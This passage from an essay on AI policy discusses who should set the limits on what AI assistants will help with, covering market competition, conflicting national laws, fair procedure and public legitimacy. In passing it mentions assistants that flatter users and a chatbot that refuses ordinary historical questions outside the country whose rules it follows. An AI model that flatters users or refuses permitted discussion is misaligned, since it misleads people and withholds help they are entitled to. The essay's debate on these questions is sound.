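But competition does little to protect people who never use the product. The minority in the campaigner's leaflet can't protect itself by switching to a stricter assistant, because the campaigner will use the most lenient one. Likewise, if nine companies refuse to explain how to build a bomb and a tenth agrees, the refusals achieve very little. Competition therefore works well for opinions, where variety is useful, but badly for violence, where the least careful company determines how much help is available. Rules against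 helping with attacks need to bind every provider, so they should be set by law.

Competition doesn't guarantee much variety either. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and many of them want the same government contracts. They also compete for users who like to be agreed with, so the market could offer assistants that flatter every kind of voter but none that tells voters something unwelcome.

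### Countries whose laws conflict

A provider with users in many countries has three simple options, all of them bad. If it applied the strictest law everywhere, a student in Ohio could not get help with an essay that is legally risky only in Britain. If it followed each country's law without question, it would refuse to discuss Navalny with Russians. If it ignored local law, it would expose its users and staff to prosecution.

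One rule can cover the worst conduct, because hardly any country lets private citizens plan a massacre or threaten a judge. For everything else, a provider needs a common rule with local exceptions. An exception should apply only to users in a country whose law binds the company, and only as far as that law requires. Where the assistant can answer but the user may face prosecution, answering with a warning does less harm than refusing.

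Some laws are so demanding that a company should leave the country rather than comply. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so it doesn't have to enforce those countries' rules on secession or extremism. The drawback of leaving is that people there then have to rely on assistants that follow the state's rules.

A model can also apply one country's rules to users in another. In early 2025, users outside China found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. An American company that adjusted a model to satisfy the US government could likewise impose those changes on users in Brazil. Testers therefore need to check both whether answers change with the user's country and whether they stay the same when they should differ.

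### People on the wrong side of the line

A boundary's legitimacy can't depend on everyone accepting it, because some of the people it restricts reject the idea behind it. Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it is used under a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably endorse. This appeal to equality can persuade the communist, who accepts that others are her equals, but it won't persuade the referendum campaigner, who denies that the minority are his.

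The campaigner may still care how the provider treats him. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents about the police and the courts in the 1980s, found that people were more willing to accept a decision against them if they thought the procedure was fair. The provider could publish the rule in advance with a leaflet like his as an example, explain the refusal, and let him appeal to someone who did not write the rule. It could also show him test results for a socialist who wants to take the vote from factory owners, so that he can see that the rule does not apply only to his side.

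Chicago's residents could vote out the government that ran their police and courts, but nobody can vote out an AI provider, which is the best reason to divide the decision among several bodies. Legislatures can define the crimes that no assistant may help with. Providers can write and publish the remaining rules, while a group of citizens deliberates on the few that are most disputed. An outside board can then check that providers apply the rules equally, and users can choose a viewpoint within them. This would be slow, and the bodies would sometimes contradict each other, but it would prevent an owner from changing the boundary overnight or a president from changing it by memorandum.

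The provider also owes a reason for the boundary to the minority, whose members may find it outrageous that an assistant will write even a debating speech against their citizenship. The strongest reason is that the same freedom lets them study and answer the argument before it wins a vote.

Both sides could ask whether they would still accept a rule if their opponents ran the company or the government. A rule against anti-capitalist or traditionalist opinions fails this test, because whoever takes over next can replace one list of banned opinions with another. A rule against helping with threats and attacks passes easily. The rule against writing the campaigner's leaflet is more contentious, but he could also benefit from it, because it would stop the assistant from writing leaflets for a party that wanted to take away his own citizenship.
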